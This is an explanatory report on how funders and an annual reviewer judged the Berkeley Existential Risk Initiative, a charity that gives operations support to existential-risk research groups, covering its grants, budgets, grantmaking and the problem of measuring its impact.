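# How Donors and Reviewers Have Judged the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

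## 2017: What BERI offered and why Open Philanthropy funded it

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free practical help to university researchers who work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. BERI hires and pays people for these researchers, buys things they need and helps run their events. This work, called operations support, lets researchers focus on research. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Andrew Critch founded the charity in 2017. Critch has a doctorate in mathematics and works on the safety of artificial intelligence. BERI's first collaborator, its word for a group it serves, was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

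A charity like BERI is hard for donors to judge because, if it does its job well, the results appear in other people's papers, which those people might have written anyway. The first funders had to decide in 2017, when BERI was a few months old and had almost no results to show.

### Money that is hard to spend

CHAI already had funding from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, which grew out of work by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook (Open Philanthropy, 2016). The grant went to the university, so CHAI had to spend it through the university's channels.

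Those channels work badly for some purchases. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, BERI's later director, posting as sawyer (2022), gave the examples of hiring a research assistant for one month at two days' notice, paying for a monthly software subscription, hiring a contractor abroad, and buying from a supplier the university does not deal with. Complaints about research bureaucracy are common. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Measuring Research Bureaucracy to Boost Scientific Efficiency and Innovation*, says researchers spend nearly half their time on administrative tasks, though it admits that systematic measures are lacking. The figure does not show whether an outside charity could save them much of that time.

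BERI argued for its model in a seven-page grant proposal to Open Philanthropy. It said that a small non-profit can try several contractors on short jobs before committing to one, and can make funding decisions quickly. It also argued that academia rewards young researchers for written research, so a doctoral student gains little by tidying a software package for release. A contractor who hopes to work in industry has more reason to do it, because the finished product is something to show employers. On this view, some useful jobs go undone at universities even when there is money for them, because nobody on the staff has a reason to take them.

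### Two requests from CHAI

A researcher who had identified a need brought it to BERI, and they discussed whether BERI could meet it. BERI's executive director then vetted the task for "impact and replaceability", in consultation with advisers. Replaceability, which concerns whether somebody else would have done the job, matters most to an outsider. If the task passed, BERI found and paid a contractor. Its standard policy was to try new people on smaller projects, typically for two months, before giving them anything large.

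CHAI's first conference, in 2017, is an example. CHAI was arranging the event at short notice, and the setup fell outside business hours, when Berkeley's own staff could not help. BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, the Berkeley administrator who assisted Russell, wrote in a testimonial that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone explained why the university had nobody to send, but it is less clear what would have happened without Heston. The conference might have gone badly, or a few graduate students might have spent an evening doing the setup.

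The second job was CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained the site. BERI lent CHAI a web developer it had on contract. From then on, Milli or a colleague emailed changes to the developer, who usually made them the same day and needed almost no oversight. The counterfactual value (what changed because of the support) is easier to see here, because the help gave Milli back some time and attention. The arrangement was a stopgap, since CHAI was already trying to hire its own contractor through the university.

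Critch's position at CHAI complicates both examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) announced in its March 2017 newsletter that Critch, until then one of its research fellows, had started a two-year stint at CHAI to help launch the research programme there. His own website lists full-time work at CHAI from 2017 to 2021. BERI's proposal describes its executive director only as a volunteer who was "also a full-time AI Safety researcher". Critch was therefore running BERI while working for the group it was helping. That surely helped him see what CHAI needed, but it also meant that nobody independent of CHAI had chosen it as the group to help or decided which of its requests deserved help.

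### The first $50,000

Critch had asked for money once before, when he requested $50,000 for BERI. In *March 2017* (2017), a short payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund, the fund's manager Nick Beckstead explained a grant of $14,838 to BERI. This was everything then held by the fund, which pools money from individual donors. The rest of the $50,000 came from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund.

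Beckstead's reasons are franker than anything that followed that year. Beckstead thought an organization outside the universities could give support faster, and wrote, "I know Critch and believe he can make this happen." Beckstead had done little to check whether someone else would have funded it, reasoning that a new venture naturally comes to a funder like Open Philanthropy first and that other likely backers would spend their money sensibly anyway. Beckstead also expected to be able to check after a year or two and "get a sense of how helpful it was". Much of the argument depends on that expectation, which makes a small early grant reasonable even with little evidence, provided that the help leaves a record someone can inspect later.

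### What BERI asked Open Philanthropy for

By the time of the proposal, BERI counted about $50,000 as available, including about $30,000 in unrestricted cash, nearly $15,000 in pledges, and a $5,000 loan due for repayment the same year. Its staff was the volunteer director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. BERI set out an 18-month budget.

| Part of the budget | Cost over 18 months | What it would pay for |
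|---|---|---|
| Core operations | $162,490 | A part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager, a contract writer and editor |
| CHAI collaboration | $241,400 | Contractors for CHAI: a machine learning engineer first, then a generalist, an event coordinator, a typesetter, a Python developer and an illustrator |
| "Stretch" goal | $245,810 | More contract work, for CHAI or for other researchers |

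The first two lines add up to $403,890, the sum BERI requested. At that rate of spending, its existing money would have lasted a little over two months. BERI gave this as its reason for applying so early, since it could not promise contractors a year of work without the funds to pay them. It also conceded that it did not "yet have a robust track record", but added that its staff had substantial ones elsewhere.

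For each dollar BERI planned to spend on contractors for CHAI, it planned to spend about 67 cents on running itself. With the stretch budget added, the same core operation would have supervised twice as much contract work, and the figure would have dropped to about 33 cents. BERI's overhead therefore looked much more reasonable if it served several collaborators than if it served only CHAI.

Second, BERI did not commit itself closely to the budget lines. It was fairly confident of the totals but intended to be "quite flexible" in moving money between roles within a collaboration. The most ambitious item was engineering for CHAI's work on AI virtual assistant software. At the other end, BERI listed office snacks, travel bookings and ergonomic desks in the stretch section, and it hoped eventually to offer nearly any amenity that a company might give its employees. This flexibility suits a service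 that responds to needs as they arise, but it also means that nobody could later hold BERI to specific items on the list, such as the illustrator.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons

In July 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded $403,890, exactly the amount of BERI's basic request. It did not fund the stretch budget and did not publicly explain why. Its public write-up of the grant, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), gives the reasons for the award in two sentences.

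Open Philanthropy had the "impression" that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend funds flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. The funder considered BERI valuable "insofar as" it could supply CHAI with this kind of support, which made BERI's value conditional on a service it had barely begun to deliver. Open Philanthropy also thought it "plausible" that BERI would be able to give similar help to other academic institutions in future. This claim was weaker still, yet the case for paying a core staff rested partly on it, because that staff was large for one client. Elsewhere on the page, other clients appear only in brackets, as a possibility.

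Daniel Dewey, who handled AI risk for Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. According to a note at the top of the page, Dewey reviewed the text but did not write it, and BERI staff also reviewed it before publication. This kind of review is reasonable because a grantee is well placed to catch factual errors, and Berkeley staff had reviewed the page on the CHAI grant in the same way. Still, a writer who knows that the grantee will read the draft has some reason to keep doubts out of it. The published page contains no reservations beyond those two hedges and does not mention Critch's position at CHAI, so it is best read as an account that both sides could accept.

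On its CHAI page, Open Philanthropy discussed the centre's other sources of income and how much more money it could absorb. It also forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Anyone could check that forecast in 2018. Open Philanthropy published no such forecast for BERI. The BERI grant was one-fourteenth the size and hardly needed the same documentation, but that ratio understates its significance. Spread evenly, the CHAI grant provided about $1.67 million over 18 months, so the BERI grant added nearly a quarter to what Open Philanthropy was paying for the centre and its support.

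Judging by the public evidence, the July grant was a bet on a plausible mechanism, supported by two small jobs for a single centre and three testimonials that BERI itself had collected. One was from Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who had not yet used the service but hoped that Oxford might benefit from it. The bet was sensible enough, since the obstacle was familiar, the remedy was simple and the sum was modest for a funder of this size. It was less clear how anyone would find out whether the grant had worked.

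### Satisfaction as a proxy

In the last section of the proposal, "Expected outcomes", BERI declined to predict any, arguing that it was too young and that its purpose was partly to react to needs that arise sporadically. It did expect collaborators to end up "feeling satisfied and supported", which it considered "a useful proxy for success" to the extent that one trusts the choice of collaborators.

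CHAI's satisfaction is decent evidence that BERI has done some good if CHAI's research lowers existential risk and its researchers are good judges of what holds them up. If the research doesn't lower existential risk, their satisfaction shows only how pleasant BERI is to deal with. The assumption about the researchers' judgment is shaky too, because Open Philanthropy was paying for the contractors. People who receive free help have little reason to complain about it and never have to decide whether it was worth the price. Satisfaction also doesn't show how much BERI helped. A researcher may be equally delighted with a same-day website fix and with an engineer who rescues a year-long project.

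BERI did propose to collect more concrete information. It would track the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, researchers' satisfaction, and the hours its contractors worked. It would also develop other measures with the researchers, such as estimates of how many hours BERI had saved them or how many interruptions it had prevented. It offered to track other things that funders cared about, if this did not take too much of its collaborators' time. But it would share the results with funders in confidence and not post them on its website.

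With those records a funder could attempt a calculation. At an illustrative $100 for an hour of a researcher's time, the grant would break even on time alone if BERI saved about 4,000 hours over 18 months, or some 52 hours a week. The estimate would be rough because it would depend on researchers' guesses about what they would otherwise have done, and it would leave out any project that could not have happened without BERI. (BERI surveyed its users on this point in January 2022.) The public could not attempt even a rough estimate in 2017. Open Philanthropy had linked the proposal from its grant page, so an outsider could read what BERI planned to spend and what two users liked about it, but could not learn how many requests BERI had turned down or why, or whether a contractor's hour saved a researcher ten minutes or a whole day. There are fair reasons for discretion, since few academics would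 want a refused request to appear on a public list. But without this information, other donors had to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgement, which they knew from two sentences.

Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the grant page to 15 December 2017, five months after the award, which left readers about two weeks with it before the year's end. By then the hope about other universities had begun to be met in a small way. FHI (2017) reported in its third-quarter update that Kyle Scott, one of two departing staff it called core to its operational success, was moving to BERI. In December FHI held a lunch on AI safety at NIPS, a large machine learning conference in California, and credited BERI with helping to organise it.

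The same month, Open Philanthropy published its staff's suggestions for individual donors, which it described as brief and informal. Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and also ran the Long-Term Future Fund, advised FHI donors to give through BERI and earmark the money for FHI. He disclosed that he had once worked at FHI. Dewey suggested BERI as a route for gifts to both CHAI and FHI. BERI's two earliest outside judges were thus colleagues, and Dewey mentioned putting personal donations into Beckstead's fund in the same post, so their agreement counts for less than two separate opinions would. Dewey wrote that money given to FHI through BERI was "slightly more flexible" than money given directly, but he did not think the difference in effectiveness was "very significant".

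## 2018 and 2019: A charity that also made grants, and a review with its BERI text removed

Dewey and Beckstead had recommended BERI as a way for other people to give to university groups. During 2018 and 2019, BERI also helped choose recipients for a much larger pool of money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk. Finding a coordinator for a conference takes different skills from deciding which research institute deserves several hundred thousand dollars, so BERI's success at one job was little evidence to an outsider that it would succeed at the other.

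### Tallinn's money

BERI made grants to individuals and charities. It announced a first round of "Project Grants" in June 2018 and ran a competition for individuals that autumn. In December, Critch asked readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, for information about three organisations that might receive grants. According to the EA Forum's page on BERI, Tallinn had given the charity more than $7 million by July 2022, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had given. Some of this was general support, which BERI could spend on anything within its mission.

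The clearest figures cover December 2018 to November 2019, when BERI granted $1,615,933, mainly to large organisations working on existential risk. The biggest grant, $600,000, went to MIRI, where Critch had worked until 2017. Larks, the pseudonymous reviewer who published these figures, wrote that BERI had "helped" Tallinn allocate the money. That wording does not make clear how many of the choices were BERI's, so readers could not tell whether the MIRI grant reflected BERI's judgement or Tallinn's.

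The total cannot include the roughly $2 million BERI gave in 2019 to start another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because that grant alone was larger than the total. According to the fund, the money came from BERI's Organizational Grants Program and originally from Tallinn. Altogether, BERI passed on about $3.6 million in roughly a year, about nine times Open Philanthropy's July 2017 grant for BERI's own services.

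By late August 2019 BERI had announced that it would hand off the part of this work that sent Tallinn's donations to charities to new teams or processes separate from BERI. Critch would oversee the handover and probably continue advising Tallinn independently. BERI kept the individual grants tied to its collaborations and had not decided whether to hold another open competition for individuals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund took over most of the grantmaking. It began as a donor-advised fund, an account from which advisers recommend grants to charities, and its advisers were BERI's board members. The separation was therefore weaker than the announcement suggested, although the fund also used a procedure that combined many evaluators' views. With the grant money held separately, outsiders could more easily see what BERI spent on helping researchers.

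In its first round the fund gave $880,000 to six organisations, including $40,000 to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded. CSER received this money on the advice of BERI's board, and it also received free help from BERI. Tallinn's donations financed the fund and provided much of BERI's own income. Anyone assessing what the free help had achieved at CSER would have had to separate its effects from those of the cash.

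### How Larks compared charities

Larks reviewed AI safety organisations for donors every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks worked in investment and compared reviewing these organisations to the work of a securities analyst, or of GiveWell in global health. Nobody else seemed to be attempting it. Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, when it had an earlier name, and disclosed having friends at many of the organisations reviewed.

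Larks read what each organisation had produced during the year and compared it with the organisation's budget. This works fairly well for research groups. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) spent about $117,000 and MIRI about $1.9 million, and Larks singled out GCRI's productivity because its budget was so much smaller.

The comparison counts a paper that a BERI engineer helped with as CHAI's output, but it counts the engineer's pay as BERI's spending. As a result, CHAI's research looks cheaper than it was, and BERI seems to have spent money without producing anything. If BERI had paid for $250,000 of engineering in 2019, when CHAI spent about $2 million, that would have added about an eighth to the cost of CHAI's research.

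Tallinn's money makes the comparison even harder. If a reviewer counts the grants as part of BERI's budget, a small service charity appears to cost millions, and the $600,000 for MIRI is counted again when MIRI spends it. Larks's estimate of reserves has a similar weakness. In 2018 Larks divided each charity's cash and promised grants by its next annual budget, after subtracting funding already committed for the year. Larks used the resulting estimate of runway, or how long the money would last, to judge how urgently a charity needed donations. Cash that BERI was holding for other charities would have inflated its runway, even though that cash would not fund BERI's own work.

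Larks also gave papers more weight than other activities, partly because they "are much easier to measure" and partly because Larks believed progress would come from persuading AI researchers, mostly through good technical work. Discussing CSER in 2017, Larks was wary of giving credit for workshops, because outsiders cannot easily judge them and a good workshop should lead to papers, which outsiders can judge. This is fair to an institute that holds a workshop and writes the resulting papers, but when BERI supplies the event coordinator, someone else gets the credit for the papers.

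Larks sometimes gave credit for helping with other people's work. After a CSER researcher edited a special issue of a journal, CSER claimed that many of the articles would not have existed without the special issue, and Larks found this plausible. BERI would need people to accept the same kind of claim about its own work. But a journal issue names its editor and lists its articles, so a sceptic at least knows which articles to ask about.

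Larks argued that young organisations should get most of their money from people who know them closely, and that strangers can take over as evidence builds up, much as a start-up eventually sells shares to the public. This assumes that organisations produce evidence strangers can assess as they age. After ten years, a research group has its own papers to show, but BERI would have a long list of contractors and perhaps of satisfied professors. The people who knew BERI closely were mostly its funders and the researchers it helped for free, so Larks's rule left the decision to people who had reasons to judge BERI favourably.

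### The missing section

Larks did not mention BERI in the 2017 review, which appeared when the charity was less than a year old. Larks did discuss a "neat paper" by Critch in the section on MIRI.

The 2018 review had a section on BERI, but only the heading and a note from Larks remain. Larks explained there that BERI had asked for the section's removal after publication, and that Larks was "reluctantly complying" as "a professional courtesy". Larks also wrote, "[I] rescind any suggestion that BERI may be a good place to donate," and apologized to readers. A second note, at the end of the review, records that Larks had removed language about BERI "at their request".

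Larks did not say why BERI had asked, and no public explanation from BERI is known. The word "any" also makes it unclear whether the section had recommended BERI.

BERI's name still appears in two places in the disclosures. Larks listed it among the organisations where friends worked, and among those whose representatives were sent drafts of their own sections before publication. The list does not show whether anyone at BERI replied.

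Larks published the conclusion in ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first. In it, Larks announced donations to CHAI and GCRI and a plan to reward individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Larks chose CHAI for the "quality and volume" of its research. Neither the conclusion nor the surviving section on CHAI mentions BERI.

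Larks withdrew any endorsement of BERI without adding criticism, so the review is no longer evidence for or against BERI's quality, and BERI's absence from the conclusion does not imply a low ranking. Larks did give reasons there for passing over other charities: AI Impacts, a small forecasting group, seemed to have enough money for 2019, and the Median Group was too new to evaluate.

In a similar case a year earlier, FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 review. Larks agreed, but said FHI would otherwise have been a strong candidate for donations. Larks still described two of FHI's papers, and donors could look up the rest. Donors lost more information when BERI's text was removed, because BERI had few public results of its own and had offered its performance records only to funders. An independent description was therefore a large part of the information available to anyone else.

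The two requests also affect how far donors can trust comparisons across the series. If charities can have their sections removed, the sections that remain will tend to be ones the charities accept, whatever BERI's own reason was. Two cases are few among so many organisations, and Larks was open about both, but one was BERI and the other was a group that BERI served. The 2018 review was also widely read and won a prize from the EA Forum, which recommended it to people who wanted to learn about the field.

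### Engineers for CHAI

Open Philanthropy, which did not have to rely on published reviews, awarded BERI another $250,000 in January 2019, about when the 18 months covered by BERI's first budget would have ended. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* gives the purpose as hiring machine learning engineers. The grant provided slightly more for this one kind of job than the 2017 budget had set aside for all of CHAI's contractors.

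This grant was earmarked, meaning it was for one named project. BERI could hire the engineers temporarily or permanently, but they had to work on its collaboration with CHAI. Open Philanthropy's one-sentence explanation was that, after conversations with "various professors and students", it believed CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Dewey again investigated the grant, and BERI's staff again saw the page before publication.

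That reason concerns what CHAI lacked and doesn't address how BERI had used the first grant, how many requests it had met, or how good its earlier contractors had been. Open Philanthropy published no later check of the kind Beckstead had expected in 2017, though Dewey may have made one privately, and a second grant is some evidence that nothing had gone badly wrong. The professors and students Open Philanthropy had consulted also stood to get the engineers' work for free.

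Larks estimated at the end of 2018 that CHAI had about two years of expenses in reserve, counting grants promised but not yet paid. If CHAI could have hired the same engineers through the university, the grant mainly freed CHAI's own money for other uses, a problem known as fungibility, and the earmark changed little. If the university could not hire them, or could not do it in time, BERI's part was essential. Open Philanthropy did not say which it believed.

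CHAI's spending may support BERI's claim that universities make money hard to use. In the 2018 review, Larks put CHAI's 2019 budget at around $3 million, and a year later reported that it had spent $2 million. An optimistic budget or slow hiring could also explain the gap, and Larks may have been working from figures that CHAI had compiled in different ways. The 2018 figure, $1.45 million, also suggests that CHAI had missed the $2 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave it an even chance of reaching within two years.

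Open Philanthropy later recommended a larger grant of $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI. According to Good Ventures, the grant paid for two years of support for CHAI but only one year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI. The funder evidently still wanted BERI to employ technical staff for the centre. In its short notice, Good Ventures did not say what the first engineers had accomplished.

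### Larks's 2019 review

Larks covered BERI again in the review at the end of 2019, and this time the section stayed up. Larks briefly described BERI's help for groups at FHI, CSER and CHAI, gave the figures for its grants, and then discussed research.

Larks looked in other people's papers for signs of BERI's support, which the earlier reviews, as far as they survive, had not done. Larks found several examples among the papers under review that year, but warned that the list might well be incomplete because authors tended not to mention BERI on the front page, where they give their university or institute. The method therefore undercounts BERI's work, to a degree that depends on where researchers acknowledge its support.

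Even a complete list would not have shown how much BERI contributed to each paper. Larks would have had to ask the authors to find that out.

Larks listed the Survival and Flourishing Fund separately, among organisations that allocate money, and declined to judge its grants because of a conflict of interest. BERI remained with the research organisations, although it wrote no research of its own. The section on BERI contained no opinion on whether its help was worth the cost. BERI had told Larks that it was not seeking public support at the time, and Larks reported this but included a link for anyone who wanted to donate anyway.

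## 2020 and 2021: Larks recommends BERI, with reservations

By the end of 2020, BERI was asking the public for donations. It had a new director, Sawyer Bernath, who took over in 2020 according to the EA Forum's page on BERI, or in 2019 according to *Sawyer Bernath*, a short biography on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. BERI had also stopped making grants to charities and now worked almost entirely on supporting researchers, so donors no longer had to judge its grantmaking.

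Bernath had a physics degree and had managed production at an optics firm and a robotics company. That is sensible training for hiring and purchasing, but less obviously for deciding which research groups deserve help. Critch could make that decision as a researcher in the field.

### New collaborators

BERI's main collaborators had been CHAI, FHI and CSER. During the COVID-19 pandemic, BERI invited other university groups to apply for its free services and said it had provided more than $1 million of support since 2017. By Larks's figures, BERI spent $3.5 million in 2019 alone, so its services were a fairly small part of its spending when it also made grants.

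Open Philanthropy helped pay for the expansion. It gave BERI $150,000 in January 2020 to help it "establish new collaborations", according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support* (2020). Unlike the previous year's grant for engineers, this was general support, so BERI was free to spend it on other things. Claire Zabel investigated the grant this time, and BERI's staff again saw the page before publication. Open Philanthropy did not explain on the page what its first two grants had achieved.

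Outsiders could at least count new collaborations. BERI took on six trial collaborators in 2020: Philip Thomas's Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Anca Dragan's InterACT lab at Berkeley, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), two pairs of researchers at Cornell, and Yale Effective Altruism, which ran discussion groups. Each would have cost $25,000 if the $150,000 had paid for all six and nothing else, but BERI had other funders, including Tallinn, and might have expanded anyway. The count also doesn't show whether any of the six did better research because of BERI's help.

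### Larks's reasons for donating

Larks's 2020 review gave a clear argument for BERI, unlike the 2019 review. Larks thought existential risk research needed the connection to mainstream academia that university groups gave it. But these groups risked being inefficient, because the central university constrained them and their academics were free to go their own way. BERI might let donors support these groups "in a targeted fashion".

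In a conclusion again encoded in ROT13, Larks wrote that BERI could "significantly boost" academic research while "maintaining a focus on the mission that might be lost with direct grants". Larks's one concern was that BERI was "something of a one-man operation". Larks had been very familiar with Critch but knew very little about Bernath. Larks found BERI "very promising" and would "probably be donating".

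The concern about Bernath fits Larks's view that people who know a young charity well should provide most of its money. Larks had lost a personal reason for confidence in BERI when Critch stopped leading it, and there was little public evidence to replace it. The entry named the groups BERI helped but no project that had gone better because of its help. In the same conclusion, Larks declined to endorse MIRI, which kept much of its research private, because it had gone many years without "tangible evidence". BERI also had little tangible evidence, but Larks was much more generous to it, apparently because Larks found its strategy persuasive.

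The strategy does explain an apparent contradiction in Larks's conclusion. Larks listed FHI among the places unlikely to benefit from extra funding, but also said that a gift to BERI would indirectly support FHI. Both can be true if FHI had enough money but could not easily use it to hire an assistant or a contractor. A gift to BERI would then help FHI more than a direct gift of the same size.

### Was BERI the only way to fund university groups?

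One reader made a stronger case for BERI in the comments on the review. The reader counted only four of the 17 leading AI safety organisations as publicly asking for donations, and considered BERI the best of them. The reader listed work from BERI's own fundraising post, including $250,000 for contracted researchers and research assistants, $170,000 for services such as productivity coaching and copy-editing, two machine learning engineers at CHAI, and two visiting senior fellows for an AI governance group at Oxford. The reader took the value of this work for granted.

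The reader then argued that BERI seemed to be "the only way" for donors to add to the funding of safety research at leading universities. CHAI, CSER and FHI were not asking the public for money. The reader guessed that this was because a direct gift might replace money the group would have received from its university or other donors, or because the university might limit how the group could spend it.

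An employee of CSER, who disclosed the connection, replied that BERI was a good choice but that all three groups were "always open to receiving donations". The reply explained how to give to each directly, so donors did not have to go through BERI. CHAI's donation page was broken, so anyone paying by card had to telephone the university's gift office. FHI also told Larks that it would still appreciate donations, and Larks planned a "significant donation" to CHAI in the same year as the probable gift to BERI.

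That doesn't settle whether it was the better way, because the reader's argument was about the effect of a direct gift, and the reply was only about whether the groups would accept one. The point about replacement is weak, since a large funder that responds to other donors' gifts by giving CHAI less can do the same to BERI, and Open Philanthropy was funding both.

The point about restrictions is better. Suppose a group urgently needs a research assistant and its university cannot hire one for three months. A gift to the university won't solve this, but a gift to BERI might. If the group needs to pay a doctoral student, which universities do all the time, a direct gift works just as well and doesn't have to cover BERI's running costs. A small donor should therefore prefer BERI when a group is short of flexible help and BERI lacks the money to provide it. The group and BERI could have told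 donors whether this was the case, but the information wasn't public. Without it, the restrictions on direct gifts are a reason to consider BERI, but they don't show that the next $1,000 would do more there.

Ozzie Gooen, a temporary manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, considered the same choice a few months later. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), Gooen explained a $60,000 grant to support SERI through BERI. Gooen guessed that funding requests made through BERI was "somewhat more valuable" than giving the groups more money directly. The reasoning was partly circular, since Gooen added that the fund would otherwise give to the groups. But Gooen also thought it "rather safe" to pay for part-time help that made existing projects run more smoothly.

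Gooen had also used BERI to pay contractors for a forecasting project called Foretold.io, and was "confident I wouldn't have been able to do this otherwise". The 2017 grant write-up lacked such direct testimony about what would have happened without BERI. But this is one satisfied user's account, and it doesn't establish how much the contractors' work was worth.

### Choosing groups but rarely refusing requests

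When Larks reviewed BERI again at the end of 2021, it had five main collaborators and ten trial ones. SERI and Thomas's lab had moved from the trial list to the main one, joining FHI, CSER and CHAI. The new trial groups included David Krueger's lab at Cambridge and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's at MIT.

Larks repeated the case for supporting university groups through BERI, and also explained how BERI decided what to do. Collaborators asked for help and BERI provided it, and BERI seemed "quite unlikely" to refuse unless a request was "literally illegal or similar". BERI used its judgement in choosing the groups, and Larks warned that donors who were not fans of those groups should probably give elsewhere.

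In 2017 BERI had described a stricter process, in which its director vetted each task for impact and replaceability. There is a good case for dropping that process, because researchers usually know what they need, and a charity that questions every software subscription would soon resemble the university offices it exists to bypass. But the looser process weakens Larks's argument from the year before. If BERI approves almost everything, it can keep the money focused on existential risk only by choosing groups that are already focused on it. Larks thought that some of CHAI's research was not about existential risk, and a BERI engineer could end up working on that research too. BERI could get around the university's rules, but it would do little about the other inefficiency Larks had identified, which was that academics pursue their own research interests.

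A donor to BERI therefore had to trust either the 15 groups or Bernath's choice of them. Few people giving $1,000 would spend the time needed to check the groups independently. Gooen estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund might take ten hours to evaluate a typical $20,000 project and more than 60 to evaluate a $4 million one, even if the larger project wanted only $20,000 from the fund.

In 2021 Larks also asked organisations, for the first time, which other organisation they would most like to see funded. Larks contacted FHI, CHAI and CSER, among others, so BERI's users had a chance to name it. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily, and general answers such as "something that seems underfunded" came a distant second. Evidently few respondents, if any, chose BERI. This is only weak evidence against it, since some organisations declined to answer and Larks did not publish individual replies.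 But it suggests that people can be happy with BERI's help without thinking it the best use of the next donation.

In both years Larks noted that BERI was "quite relaxed about getting credit", so researchers did not always mention its help in their acknowledgements. This saved researchers a small chore, but it also removed the main evidence of BERI's help that Larks had tried to use in 2019. One long paper in the 2020 review did list BERI as an author affiliation, but BERI's founder, Critch, was one of the authors, so the listing probably reflected his research more than any service BERI had provided. BERI could have stayed just as relaxed about acknowledgements and still published a list of the projects it had helped, with the researchers' permission.

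### Runway and earmarked gifts

Larks estimated BERI's runway in both reviews. The 2021 estimate was 1.2 years, based on $2.4 million in reserves and $2.0 million of planned spending.

| | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and pledged funding | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Planned spending for the next year | $2.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Runway | 0.96 years | 1.2 years |

The runway grew only because BERI planned to spend less. If it had spent $2.3 million in 2022, as it did in 2021, the same reserves would have lasted about 12.5 months. Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves. For BERI, 18 months of reserves would have been $3.0 million, so by that standard it could still use about $600,000.

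Larks called the estimate "very naïve". It is especially weak for BERI because pledged funding can include money reserved for one collaborator, which BERI could not use to pay its own staff or help anyone else. Larks published no breakdown, so BERI may have had less than 1.2 years to find money for its core operation.

Donors could also earmark gifts for a particular collaborator. Larks guessed that earmarking would make almost no difference for small donors, putting fungibility at "~100%". Suppose BERI plans to spend $100,000 of its general funds on CSER, and a donor gives it $1,000 for CSER only. BERI can put the gift towards the planned $100,000 and spend the $1,000 of general funds this frees up on CHAI. BERI has then respected the donor's wishes, but CSER still receives $100,000, the same as it would have without the gift.

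A $150,000 gift for CSER would be only about 67% fungible, because BERI would have to spend at least $50,000 more there than it had planned. Either gift helps BERI by giving it more money overall. But a donor who admires CSER and dislikes CHAI's research can't avoid supporting CHAI by earmarking $1,000.

### The Long-Term Future Fund pays for a developer

The Long-Term Future Fund's largest grant to BERI in 2021 was $250,000, earmarked for a software developer to work with Thomas for 12 months. BERI probably would not have spent that much on this one job without the grant, since dividing its $2.0 million budget for 2022 equally among its 15 collaborators would have given each about $133,000.

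The developer was to build a library of Seldonian algorithms, machine learning methods that let a user define unwanted behaviour and limit its probability. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who evaluated the grant, wrote in the fund's *December 2021* payout report (by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) that the Seldonian approach "centers real safety concerns in a useful way", but he was less excited about the existing algorithms. The grant was mainly meant to help Thomas develop the general approach.

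Hubinger's biggest reservation was that Thomas had very little experience hiring and managing engineers, and might struggle to turn the money into productive work. BERI and Hubinger had both given Thomas some help with this. BERI's help therefore went beyond getting around university rules, since it also addressed the weakness most likely to spoil the project. But because Hubinger had helped too, it is hard to say how much of any success would be due to BERI.

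This grant was easier to follow up than general support for BERI, because after a year an outsider could check whether the library existed and whether anyone used it. Donors waited more than seven months after the grant round ended for an explanation, which Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, and her colleagues posted on the EA Forum on 18 August 2022. Bergal also worked for Open Philanthropy, so BERI's institutional funders were still closely connected.

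### Larks's second choice

Larks had already decided to donate to the Long-Term Future Fund, but wrote in the decoded conclusion of the 2021 review that "BERI probably would have been my second pick". Larks explained that many of the best research organisations were companies or already had enough money, while others disclosed too little for anyone to evaluate them. The fund's public disclosure had also been weak that year, but Larks had seen more in private and valued its support for individual researchers. Larks gave no separate reason for putting BERI second.

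Larks also insisted that the choice was not a "recommendation". Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest during the year, and another ethical obligation prevented disclosing them all. Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. Readers could not tell whether Larks had any connection to BERI, or which way it might bias the review. They could still check the arguments about university groups and earmarked gifts, but they had to take the ranking on trust.

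Larks's first choice was a fund that also supported BERI. By Larks's count, the fund had granted about $4.96 million in 2021, including $250,000 for Thomas's developer, roughly 5% of the total.

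## 2022 to 2026: Grants for named projects, user surveys and the problem of measurement

Larks's 2021 review was the last in the series. Larks later explained that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful" work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. They got plenty of votes on the EA Forum, but so did posts that took much less effort. When someone asked whether donors had acted on the reviews, Larks replied that some had mentioned doing so, sometimes years later and generally without saying how much difference the reviews had made. Larks had the same difficulty measuring impact as BERI, since a review's results appear in other people's donations.

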